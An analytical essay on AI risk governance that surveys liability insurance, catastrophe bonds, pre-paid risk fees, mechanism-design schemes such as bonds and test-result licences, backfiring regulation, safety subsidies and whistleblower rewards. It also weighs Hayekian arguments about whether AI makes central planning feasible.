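A government could also require developers to carry liability insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to make the required amount rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Unlike an IVO, the insurer would have its own money at stake.

Compulsory cover of a few hundred million dollars would largely solve the judgment-proof problem for a company the size of Character.AI, but it would do little to solve it for the largest developers. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is less than a thousandth of the $500 billion in the example. Any safety gain from insuring such a developer would have to come from the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices.

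Insurance can also make policyholders more careless, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. That is most likely where companies would take too little care without insurance, as they do when they are judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages they might owe), racing for customers, or expecting a government rescue. Trout therefore sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders, since customers already punish a company whose product hurts them.

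Past cases suggest that insurers can reduce risk, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, which encouraged brick building in Philadelphia after 1752. An insurer that covers a whole street has more reason than any single owner to stop fires from spreading, because it would pay for the damage to every house. The paper also credits insurers with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in American road deaths per mile during the twentieth century. However, the insurers' safety institute opened only in 1959, and roads, medicine and federal rules also improved over the century.

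Workers' compensation is closer to Weil's proposal. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Insurers then sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, as Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. But factory injuries were common, so insurers soon learned which machines were dangerous.

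Nuclear power is a better test of whether insurers can judge rare disasters. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right. Trout gives them part of the credit for the industry's later safety record, though a federal agency also regulated every plant.

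The strongest evidence on the other side comes from cyber insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and seldom enforced them. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more attacks. Some insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from telling a customer what had gone wrong, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Trout fairly replies that insurers have recently improved by scanning customers' systems continuously and insisting on measures such as multi-factor authentication, but these improvements took more than two decades.

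Based on such cases, Trout prefers a single specialised insurer to cover the few major frontier AI developers against catastrophe, because insurers competing for customers are tempted to undercut each other and check less. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The government would probably have to require the cover. It would also have to ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive only moves the parent's money between accounts.

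If every frontier developer had to use a single insurer, and that insurer could refuse to cover an unsafe model, it would have much of the power of a planner. If the developers owned the insurer, the industry would in effect be planning for itself. One advantage over a price-setting board is that the insurer's owners would lose money if they set premiums too low.

### Insurers in retreat

Insurers are currently more inclined to avoid AI risk than to manage it. By April 2026, according to CSIS, American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. One insurer's proposed wording excluded claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because somebody alleged that AI was involved.

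CSIS relies on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which found that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine standard tests of insurability. Losses could be too large, because a flaw in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers also cannot predict the size of a typical claim. False output from a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. And insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, so they struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones.

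The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Developers also protect themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. A hospital or law firm can therefore bear a loss even though OpenAI knows far more about how the model fails. If a price on risk is meant to make people use what they know, the cost often falls on a party that knows too little to serve that purpose well.

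The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insurers' retreat from AI are exaggerated and that a specialist market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Several insurers already sell AI policies, though with limits of at most $50 million. In the meantime, CSIS wants government to prepare for the largest losses with an arrangement like the one for nuclear accidents. Under one version, private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government would backstop both. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, and it received funding for the research from Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes them.

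### Selling the risk to investors

Investors might supply money that insurers will not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on bonds that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. The entity holds the investors' money in safe assets as collateral, and the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a catastrophe defined in the bond's terms occurs before the bond matures, the collateral helps pay for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

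The coupon has to be high because nobody knows how likely a loss is. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and demand another four to six times that to compensate for the uncertainty, which makes the coupon 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of collateral.

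Each developer's bond coupon would include a surcharge based on an index of its audited safety practices, so that safer developers paid less. The index's reliability would depend heavily on who compiled it and who paid for it. Before 2008, issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities, and those agencies gave high ratings to many risky mortgage securities.

Choosing what should trigger a payout is also difficult. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not correspond to a real catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about blame, but it makes careful developers share the cost of a careless one's failure.

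Investors would also lose money at a bad time, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably bring down AI shares too. AI Frontiers suggests that they could offset this by betting against technology shares. It adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than people had assumed. A lack of buyers might equally mean that investors did not trust the trigger or the index.

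Even $500 million would cover only 1/20,000 of a $10 trillion harm. Bonds could therefore help compensate victims of a moderate disaster and give the public a rough market estimate of its likelihood, but they would not make a developer pay for a very large one.

### Payment in advance

Governments already insure AI catastrophes in practice, since they would have to help the victims and might rescue important companies, but they charge nothing for it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that any developer training a model above a set size be required to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each one was in a regular survey.

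In the $10 trillion example, a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster would mean a fee of $10 billion. If the experts agreed that the $1 billion precaution halved the chance, the fee would fall to $5 billion, so the company would take the precaution. The company's wealth no longer limits its incentive to take precautions, as long as it can afford the fee.

Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would pay survey respondents through a scoring rule designed to reward honesty, make most of them independent experts, and perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Each developer would still have a reason to exaggerate its competitors' risks. The survey would also have to ask about each developer's safeguards. Trout points out that American nuclear plants paid the government an indemnity fee based only on their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason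 to run a plant more carefully. A fee based only on the size of a training run would likewise give developers no reason to take more care.

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would add nothing to a project that one developer funds with $4 million, but would raise the total to $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each. This is meant to encourage shared research, which liability alone does not do.

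The AI safety researcher Nate Soares reaches a similar idea from strict libertarian principles in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. A libertarian can object when a neighbour's factory fills the air with lead dust, and demand payment for the damage. Soares argues that imposing a risk of damage one could never pay for is also a kind of theft, because the risk-taker keeps the gains and leaves others with the losses. Ordinary insurance would not help, since an insurer would sell cover against the end of the world knowing it would never have to pay. He concludes that the developer must pay everyone it endangers in advance, and pay enough to make the risk acceptable to them.

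One commenter calculated a price for AI risk from forecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100. Valuing the world at twenty years of its total output, the commenter arrived at about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 per person. The commenter called this a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life.

Other commenters doubted that people could agree on the probability, and feared that lawmakers with the power to punish expected harm would use it against harmless activities. Another observed that some people would not accept a large risk of death for any sum. One such person could block the activity if everyone had to consent, whereas letting officials set the price would impose the risk on people who might have refused it and make the payment close to a tax. Soares does not expect any government to adopt the scheme, and in practice favours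 an internationally coordinated, state-enforced shutdown of AI development.

### After extinction

Liability and insurance cannot pay out after human extinction, because there would be nobody to sue or to compensate. A catastrophe bond would not price the risk beforehand either. Investors would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bond, so they would not ask for a higher coupon to cover it. Liability, insurance and bonds can still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, if precautions against smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

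Weil's punitive damages can work despite this limit only if near misses come first, are fairly common and have the same causes as the catastrophe. Trout's fee and Soares's payment are less affected because developers pay while everyone is still alive. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay claims after extinction either, so for that risk the fee is useful only because it encourages care and funds research.

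In each of these three schemes, a court, a survey or a legislature must put a figure on something that has never happened. Developers would still choose how to reduce their risk, but the price would be set collectively rather than by trade. Weil would go further towards planning if warnings proved rare, and suggests that developers might then need approval before release, as drug companies do.

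## Mechanism design for developers who know more than their regulators

Setting a price on AI risk requires an estimate of that risk. The developer usually has the best one, but it may face a higher fee or a delay if it shares that estimate honestly. Mechanism design addresses such problems by starting with a desired outcome and working backwards to rules that lead self-interested people with private information to produce it.

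### Markets and plans as rules for messages

In 1960 Leonid Hurwicz found a way to describe both markets and plans as mechanisms. The Nobel Prize (2007) summary of his work defines a mechanism as a game in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every set of messages. In Lange's scheme, mills and customers report quantities of steel, and the board applies a rule to these reports to set a new price. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the object goes to the highest bidder. When a government regulates AI, the developer's message may be a safety report, and the outcome is whether it may release a model.

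An economist can then ask of any such arrangement how much each person has to know and report, which was Hayek's question, and whether anyone gains by reporting falsely, which Hurwicz asked later.

Results in mechanism design do not always favour decentralised decisions. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, recalled that in some economies with harmful externalities such as pollution, where people start out knowing only their own situation, no fixed number of figures passed between them can guarantee an efficient outcome, even if everybody tells the truth. The risk of AI accidents is also an externality, so there may be no perfect scheme for dealing with it. A designer can still look for a scheme that improves on the present arrangement.

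### The revelation principle

A regulator could choose among many schemes, with different forms, fees and penalties. The revelation principle narrows the search to schemes that ask developers for the truth and make honesty their best response. These can achieve any outcome that another scheme would produce when developers act in their own interest.

In symbols, let θ stand for what the developer privately knows, such as its model's risk. The developer sends a message *s*, and the rule *g* turns it into an outcome *g*(*s*), which is worth *u*(*g*(*s*), θ) to the developer. Call its best message *s*\*(θ). By definition,

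*u*(*g*(*s*\*(θ)), θ) ≥ *u*(*g*(*s*), θ) for every message *s*.

Now suppose the regulator asks for θ directly and promises the outcome *h*(θ) = *g*(*s*\*(θ)). A developer that falsely reports θ′ gets *g*(*s*\*(θ′)), which it could have had under the old scheme and did not want. So

*u*(*h*(θ), θ) ≥ *u*(*h*(θ′), θ) for every θ′,

and the developer does best by telling the truth. In effect, the regulator works out the developer's most profitable lie and acts on it, so the developer no longer needs to lie. The argument also covers several developers, as long as each expects the others to be honest.

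A designer can therefore calculate the best honest scheme and know that no other scheme will do better. People had previously relied on something close to trial and error for complicated decisions, according to the Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory*.

The principle does not guarantee that the best honest scheme will be good. In Myerson's example of a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value, the best possible plan still loses a worthwhile sale one time in twelve. The principle also does not guarantee that people will give the answers the designer hoped for, because the same rules can have several equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Myerson's plan of splitting the difference has three. In one the seller always claims a high value, in another the buyer always claims a low one, and in the third both sometimes lie.

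The proof also assumes a trustworthy mediator, who keeps reports confidential and sticks to the announced rule. A developer that admits to a 10 per cent risk must trust the regulator not to use the admission against it next year. The developer can also report only what it can put into words or numbers, which leaves out tacit knowledge.

### A bond or a test

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model has a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. The regulator knows only that the chance is one of these two, and offers the developer a choice. The developer can release the model slowly, with public testing, and lose $50 million through the delay. Or it can post a bond and release the model at once, forfeiting the bond if a serious accident follows and getting it back otherwise.

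With a bond of size B (in millions of dollars), the safer developer expects to lose 0.01B and chooses speed if that is below 50. The riskier one expects to lose 0.10B and chooses testing if that is above 50. Any bond between $500 million and $5 billion therefore separates them:

| Bond ($ million) | Safer developer's expected loss | Riskier developer's expected loss | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
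| 300 | 3 | 30 | Both release at once |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | Safer releases at once, riskier tests |
| 6,000 | 60 | 600 | Both test |

The regulator learns which developer's model is riskier without examining either one. The bond also gives developers a reason to reduce risk. If the bond is $1 billion, a developer that cuts its risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent can post it at an expected loss of $10 million instead of delaying at a cost of $50 million. It would therefore spend up to $40 million to reduce the risk.

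Telling the safer model from the riskier one is useful only for accidents of moderate size. If testing would prevent the accident, and the delay costs society as much as it costs the developer, a fast release at 1 per cent risk is worthwhile only if the accident would do less than $5 billion of harm. For anything worse, even the safer model should be tested, so the regulator can require testing of everyone without needing to know who would have told the truth.

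The scheme fails if the developer cannot post a large enough bond. Suppose a company can raise only $400 million. If the regulator accepts that amount, the riskier developer expects to lose $40 million and releases at once. If the regulator insists on $1 billion, a company with a safe model and little money has to test anyway, so the regulator can no longer infer from a decision to test that the model is risky.

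The bond also fails if the developer does not know its own model's risk. A company that believes its risk is 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent will choose speed at any bond below $5 billion, and the regulator will take this as a sign of safety. The bond separates confident developers from worried ones, but the confident ones may not be safer. For frontier AI this is probably the worse problem, because the largest companies can raise large sums but nobody has much experience with such accidents.

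Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about taxes on expected harm, which fall short because developers hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot see those beliefs. Their alternative policy first determines whether a system can be released immediately or must enter a sandbox, a trial with limited exposure. The trial results then determine whether the system is released to the public or withdrawn. An earlier version of the paper (2023) favoured combining compulsory testing with liability, which came close to the ideal when tests were cheap, even for developers with limited liability. Both versions make the outcome depend less on what a developer believes beforehand, but somebody still has to choose the trial and interpret its results.

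### Betting on test results

A bond that depends on one rare accident gives the regulator very little evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of tests instead. A company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its system performs. The regulator designs the licences so that a company that breaks the rule cannot expect to recover its fee from any of them, while a company that obeys it can expect to profit from at least one.

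A regulator can build such a licence by letting the company bet on its own results. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and the fee is $15 million. The licence starts out worth the fee. Each refusal multiplies its value by 1.1, and each failure cuts it to a tenth. At exactly 90 per cent this is a fair bet, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. After ten tests, the licence is worth about $35 million on average for a model that refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and about $5 million for one that refuses 80 per cent. A company that knows its model refuses only 80 per cent expects to lose money, so it doesn't buy the licence.

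Singh and colleagues tried a related scheme on programs that tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared in front of water, so a program could do well by relying on the background. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250, a program trained to also handle pictures with unusual backgrounds reached the maximum, while one trained in the ordinary way never recovered the fee.

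They also proved that a scheme of this kind can keep out every offender and admit everyone else only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. (The set of failing results must also be closed, a technical condition about its boundary.) Many sensible rules do not meet this condition. Suppose a system must be more than 70 per cent accurate for men and also for women. One model scores 90 for men and 60 for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that answers each query with one of them at random scores 75 for both groups and passes. A regulator that blocks this company will also turn away an honest one whose single model scores 75 for both groups, because the evidence looks the same.

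Checklists of separate requirements usually have this flaw, even when each requirement would be enforceable on its own. A rule about average accuracy avoids it, but a system that meets the rule may still serve one group badly. The betting scheme also needs tests that are relevant to the danger, and ten questions provide little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a hundred releases.

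### How a weak rule can lower safety

Rules can have unintended effects even when nobody hides information. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer, which builds a model for many uses, and a specialist, which adapts it for one field such as medicine. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level for one or both. The general developer then invests in the model's safety and performance. The specialist invests further in both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. Either can withdraw if it expects a loss, in which case neither earns anything.

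In the simplest case, the two companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 1, and a company that adds *x* units of safety pays *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5. The developer receives 0.25 as its half of the revenue from safety and keeps 0.1875 after costs of 0.0625.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the product already reaches. The developer can then invest nothing in safety and rely on the specialist to reach the minimum. Its share of the revenue falls to 0.2, but it has no costs, so its profit rises. The specialist still makes a profit on the whole product and does no more than the law requires. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

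A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in this model. A rule that applies to the specialist can backfire only if its minimum is no higher than the level the market would reach without it. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with the quadratic costs used here, at least one backfiring rule exists if both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation and work on one does not make the other too expensive. Letting the companies negotiate their shares of the revenue did not remove the problem.

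Stronger rules for both companies can make everyone better off. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1, safety doubles, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Neither company would have done this alone, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives half the revenue, but the law lets each rely on the other to do its part.

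Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, replies with a model in which weak rules do not backfire. Several specialists compete, and each negotiates an access fee after the developer has invested. The results seem to differ because of how the developer earns its money. In Tsoy's model, a specialist that has to meet a minimum standard will pay more for an AI model that already comes close to it, so the developer profits from saving its customers work. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the developer gets a share of revenue and nothing for reducing the specialist's expenses. Which model fits better therefore depends on real contracts, and developers today sell access in a way that is closer to Tsoy's fee. But Tsoy deals with everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as unqualified legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risk.

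### Rewards for safety work

Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest too little in safety, because it has to share the gains with its customers, and that a subsidy could help. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a set of such rewards. One of them, a tax credit for safety research, would be modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which drew rich pharmaceutical companies towards rare diseases they had neglected. Arbel argues that AI companies likewise have plenty of money but spend little on safety. OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but the team received 1 or 2 per cent.

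Other rewards would work through customers. Businesses could receive a tax credit of perhaps 10 per cent for using AI services with a safety certificate, which would also affect foreign developers that sell in the United States. The government could give companies with a good safety record priority in its purchasing. To spread discoveries, Arbel would let a company patent a safety method but require the company to license it to competitors at a modest price.

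Rewarding developers with prestige may be cheaper than any of these. A national quality award with no cash prize produced benefits estimated at 820 times its cost. Workplaces in a voluntary government safety programme have injury rates about half their industry's average, although this is weaker evidence than it looks because safe workplaces are more likely to apply. Arbel proposes adding a presidential medal for AI safety.

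The main difficulty with a credit for safety research is that such research is hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable. Arbel replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the trouble. But a company may need only to relabel research it would have done anyway. With a 20 per cent credit, relabelling $500 million of research brings in $100 million. The bond works because it costs a risky developer more than a safe one, whereas any developer can claim the credit by calling its research safety research. The credit therefore depends on the audits that Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal have designed to go with it.

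Arbel recommended rewards partly because binding rules had little support in Washington in April 2026. The FRONTIER Act has since been introduced in Congress, so rewards are no longer the only option.

### Paying insiders to speak

A regulator can also get information from the developer's staff. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that employees can detect risks in the AI industry much better than regulators can. Employees also may not share the company's interest in hiding a danger. If 20 people know about a problem and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 64 per cent.

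*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends paying whistleblowers a share of any fine that results. Two American financial regulators already pay 10 to 30 per cent. One of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, according to LawAI, a legal research group. That averages about $5 million per person. Money played a part in 27 per cent of the 30 cases, although it was rarely offered. At least 57 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

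A whistleblower promised a share of any fine gets nothing if no law was broken, and many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal, as Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would therefore protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. It offers them no money, because Congress usually adds awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could also fail to protect evaluators hired to test frontier models, who are among the people best placed to notice a danger.

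A developer can pay for reports even when there is no law to enforce. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. But *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that such programmes often exclude harmful content and misuse, and many companies accept only narrow kinds of security flaw. Each company decides which discoveries to pay for, and has little reason to pay for evidence that would delay its own product.

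### Who designs the rules

To set the bond, the regulator needs to know roughly what the risks might be, but not which developer is riskier. The range of workable bonds was wide because one risk was ten times the other. If the two risks were 4 and 5 per cent, the bond would have to lie between $1 billion and $1.25 billion.

The regulator also has to know what delay costs each developer. Suppose the riskier developer is leading the race and would lose $600 million by waiting, while the safer one would lose $50 million. The riskier developer would choose testing only if the bond were above $6 billion, but the safer one would refuse any bond above $5 billion, so no single bond would lead the riskier developer to test and the safer one to post the bond. Asking developers what they would lose does not help much, because one that claims to lose little can hope for a smaller bond. These costs also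 depend on each company's plans and its rivals' progress, and may change within weeks. Part of Hayek's objection therefore still applies. The designer needs far fewer facts than Lange's board did, but some of them are still known only to the developers.

The designer and the enforcers also need honest motives. Hurwicz pointed out that real players can also break the rules. A developer with a $1 billion bond at stake has a strong reason to hide an accident or blame it on a customer, and the rules work only if developers do better by obeying than by cheating. Enforcing the rules requires officials, who may be lazy, corrupt or hoping for a job in the industry, and supervisors to watch them. *The Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* adds that people who can choose an institution can be expected to choose one that serves their own interests.

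Governments also have to keep their promises. In another of Myerson's examples, a ruler who can seize capital at will attracts no investment, but can attract plenty by accepting that any attempt to seize capital will carry roughly an even chance of losing power. A regulator that holds billions in bonds, or confidential admissions of risk, would need to constrain itself in some similar way before developers would trust it.

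Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026) modelled users, AI developers and regulators who copy whatever has worked for others, and found that safe AI requires regulators to have their own incentives to regulate well. Government rewards for good regulators produced some safe development, but only if the technology was not too risky. Safe development also emerged when users trusted AI only if its regulators were effective, provided that regulation was not too expensive.

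The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guardians. Hurwicz was more hopeful, since some officials are honest, officials can watch one another in a circle, and voters can remove those who fail. But voters can recognise a bribe more easily than a bond that is too small, because the bond may look adequate until an accident happens.

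## Whether the knowledge that safety needs can be brought to one place

Even an honest regulator with well-designed rules has to know something about the models it oversees. Defenders of the market doubt that any planner could gather enough of this knowledge. One reply is that AI makes scattered knowledge much easier to collect than it was in 1945, when Hayek made this argument. Another is that the knowledge AI safety requires was never very scattered, because a few companies hold most of it.

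### A headquarters and its cafés

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model whether AI makes central control more efficient. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, as in a café chain where each manager runs one café. All three decide how much effort to put into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat.

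They then split the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Someone who could earn money without the others gets more, so they have more reason to make the effort. Owning a café matters because the owner can still use it if the others walk away.

Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of an extra hour of a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. If λ is 1.5, the hour is worth 50% more. Local autonomy, α, ranges from 0 to 1 and compares what the hour is worth to a manager running a café alone with what it is worth when headquarters helps to run that café.

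Suppose an extra hour is worth *v* when a manager works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the hour is worth λ*v* in that partnership, to which the Shapley rule gives a weight of one sixth. If the managers own their cafés, the hour is worth only *v* in the partnership, but the manager could also earn α*v* alone, which has a weight of one half. What the three earn together counts equally in both cases. A manager therefore works harder under central ownership if

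λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α (Proposition 1). With α at 0.2, central ownership produces more only if coordination raises the value of a manager's effort by more than 60 per cent.

Proposition 2 adds Hayek's point about local knowledge by assuming that a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, which only its manager has. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning both cafés, because when it works with one manager, nobody present knows how to run the other café. A manager who owns a café can run it without headquarters, and so has more reason to learn. Local ownership therefore produces more as long as the knowledge cannot be transferred.

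AI could change this result by turning what managers know into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, which began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers could see what each shop sold, and they decided what it would stock. Once knowledge can be sent this way, headquarters can own it along with the shop, and Proposition 1 applies again.

Headquarters may still be unable to handle everything it receives. Proposition 3 allows for N similar managers, of whom headquarters can keep track of only K. Central ownership produces more if

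λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the second factor is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. The threshold then falls as headquarters can handle more cafés:

| Cafés headquarters can handle (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises K, because a model can search large records quickly and read far more at once than a person can. A chain with a λ of 1.5 would pass the test once its headquarters could handle nine of the ten cafés.

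The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership may still produce more when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own work is especially valuable. As the threshold falls, central ownership is certain to produce more in a wider range of cases in the model, but this does not show how many real businesses are in that range. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite American retailing, where the four largest companies' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Much of that rise came before modern AI, so it is only indirect evidence of what AI will do.

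They acknowledge that AI handles common situations better than rare ones, for which there is little data, and dangerous mistakes often happen in rare situations. They also acknowledge that local decisions may work better when change is rapid. Both limits apply to frontier AI.

The model is about who should own parts of a firm, not who should limit the risks the firm takes. It includes only the earnings of headquarters and the managers, so it leaves out externalities such as the risk of AI accidents. Proposition 2 is a good reason to leave research methods to a developer's engineers, but it doesn't follow that the developer should also decide how much danger is acceptable.

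### What AI may fail to collect

Knowledge can also move away from headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, the economist Goldfarb points out that a franchise's head office has much of the tacit knowledge, such as knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while a manual often already spells out the local work. With capable AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but expect control to be centralized where coordination matters greatly. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

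A more basic objection is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. A planner with perfect records of what people wanted in 1978 would still have rejected the idea, because people came to want a Walkman partly through seeing one.

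The essay is less convincing when it argues that machines cannot acquire certain kinds of tacit knowledge. It describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower, and argues that any recording would leave out cues nobody thought to record. It accepts that self-driving cars have learned a skill the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought could not be taught through theory, but replies that driving is simpler than reading people. That may be true, but the driving example suggests that machines may also learn other skills thought to be unteachable.

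The Walkman argument is stronger because it does not depend on what machines can record. But it supports letting many people experiment, including people who work for the planner, such as a government team that attacks models to see how their safeguards fail.

Prediction has limits too. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises a paper in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a contest to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The 160 teams used machine learning on years of detailed data, but their models did "only slightly better" than chance. The contest predates today's AI models, but Sunstein attributes the poor results to a lack of relevant data, which a better model cannot supply. He accepts that AI might give an accurate range of probabilities even where it cannot predict a particular outcome. A planner probably couldn't foresee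 what millions of people will do with a new model, but it might not need to if it only has to decide whether one kind of misuse is likely enough to justify a limit.

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu questioned whether a market in AI would keep information decentralised. Google and Microsoft were then leading the industry, and Acemoglu could imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from a single model. The leading companies have changed since, but there are still only a few. Acemoglu concluded that keeping information decentralised might require regulation. This uses Hayek's argument, which usually supports free markets, to support intervening in them.

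AI has probably weakened Hayek's argument that a central planner cannot collect and process what people already know. It has weakened the argument about discovery much less, since a planner with excellent data can still fail to think of a new product like the Walkman.

### A simulated planner that always wins

A computer simulation seems at first to favour planning much more strongly. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) modelled economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A planner estimated demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculated how much each sector should produce, and prioritised essential goods. In an ordinary market, firms responded to prices over ten rounds. A second market had smoother prices and more protection against shortages.

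A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. It combined them using many different sets of weights, since people disagree about what matters most. These were the average losses, where lower is better:

| Simulated economies | Planner | Ordinary market | Improved market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in the main run | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
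| 5 held back for a further test | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 more, with harsher shocks | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner did better than both markets in all 115 economies. Fernández Salguero also used a program to search for shocks that would make the planner do worse than the improved market. It found none, but it took only 18 search steps in each of five cases. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, while the ordinary market left 78 per cent.

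Fernández Salguero then explains why these results are poor evidence for planning. The program assigned the 140 firms to sectors at random, which left about 59 sectors without a firm on average (61 in one typical economy, or 40.7 per cent), and no new firms could enter to fill the gaps. The planner supplied every sector and had a rule to raise the supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand where capacity allowed, while the markets had no such rule. The program also set the planner's violations of rights to zero in advance, so no test could reveal any.

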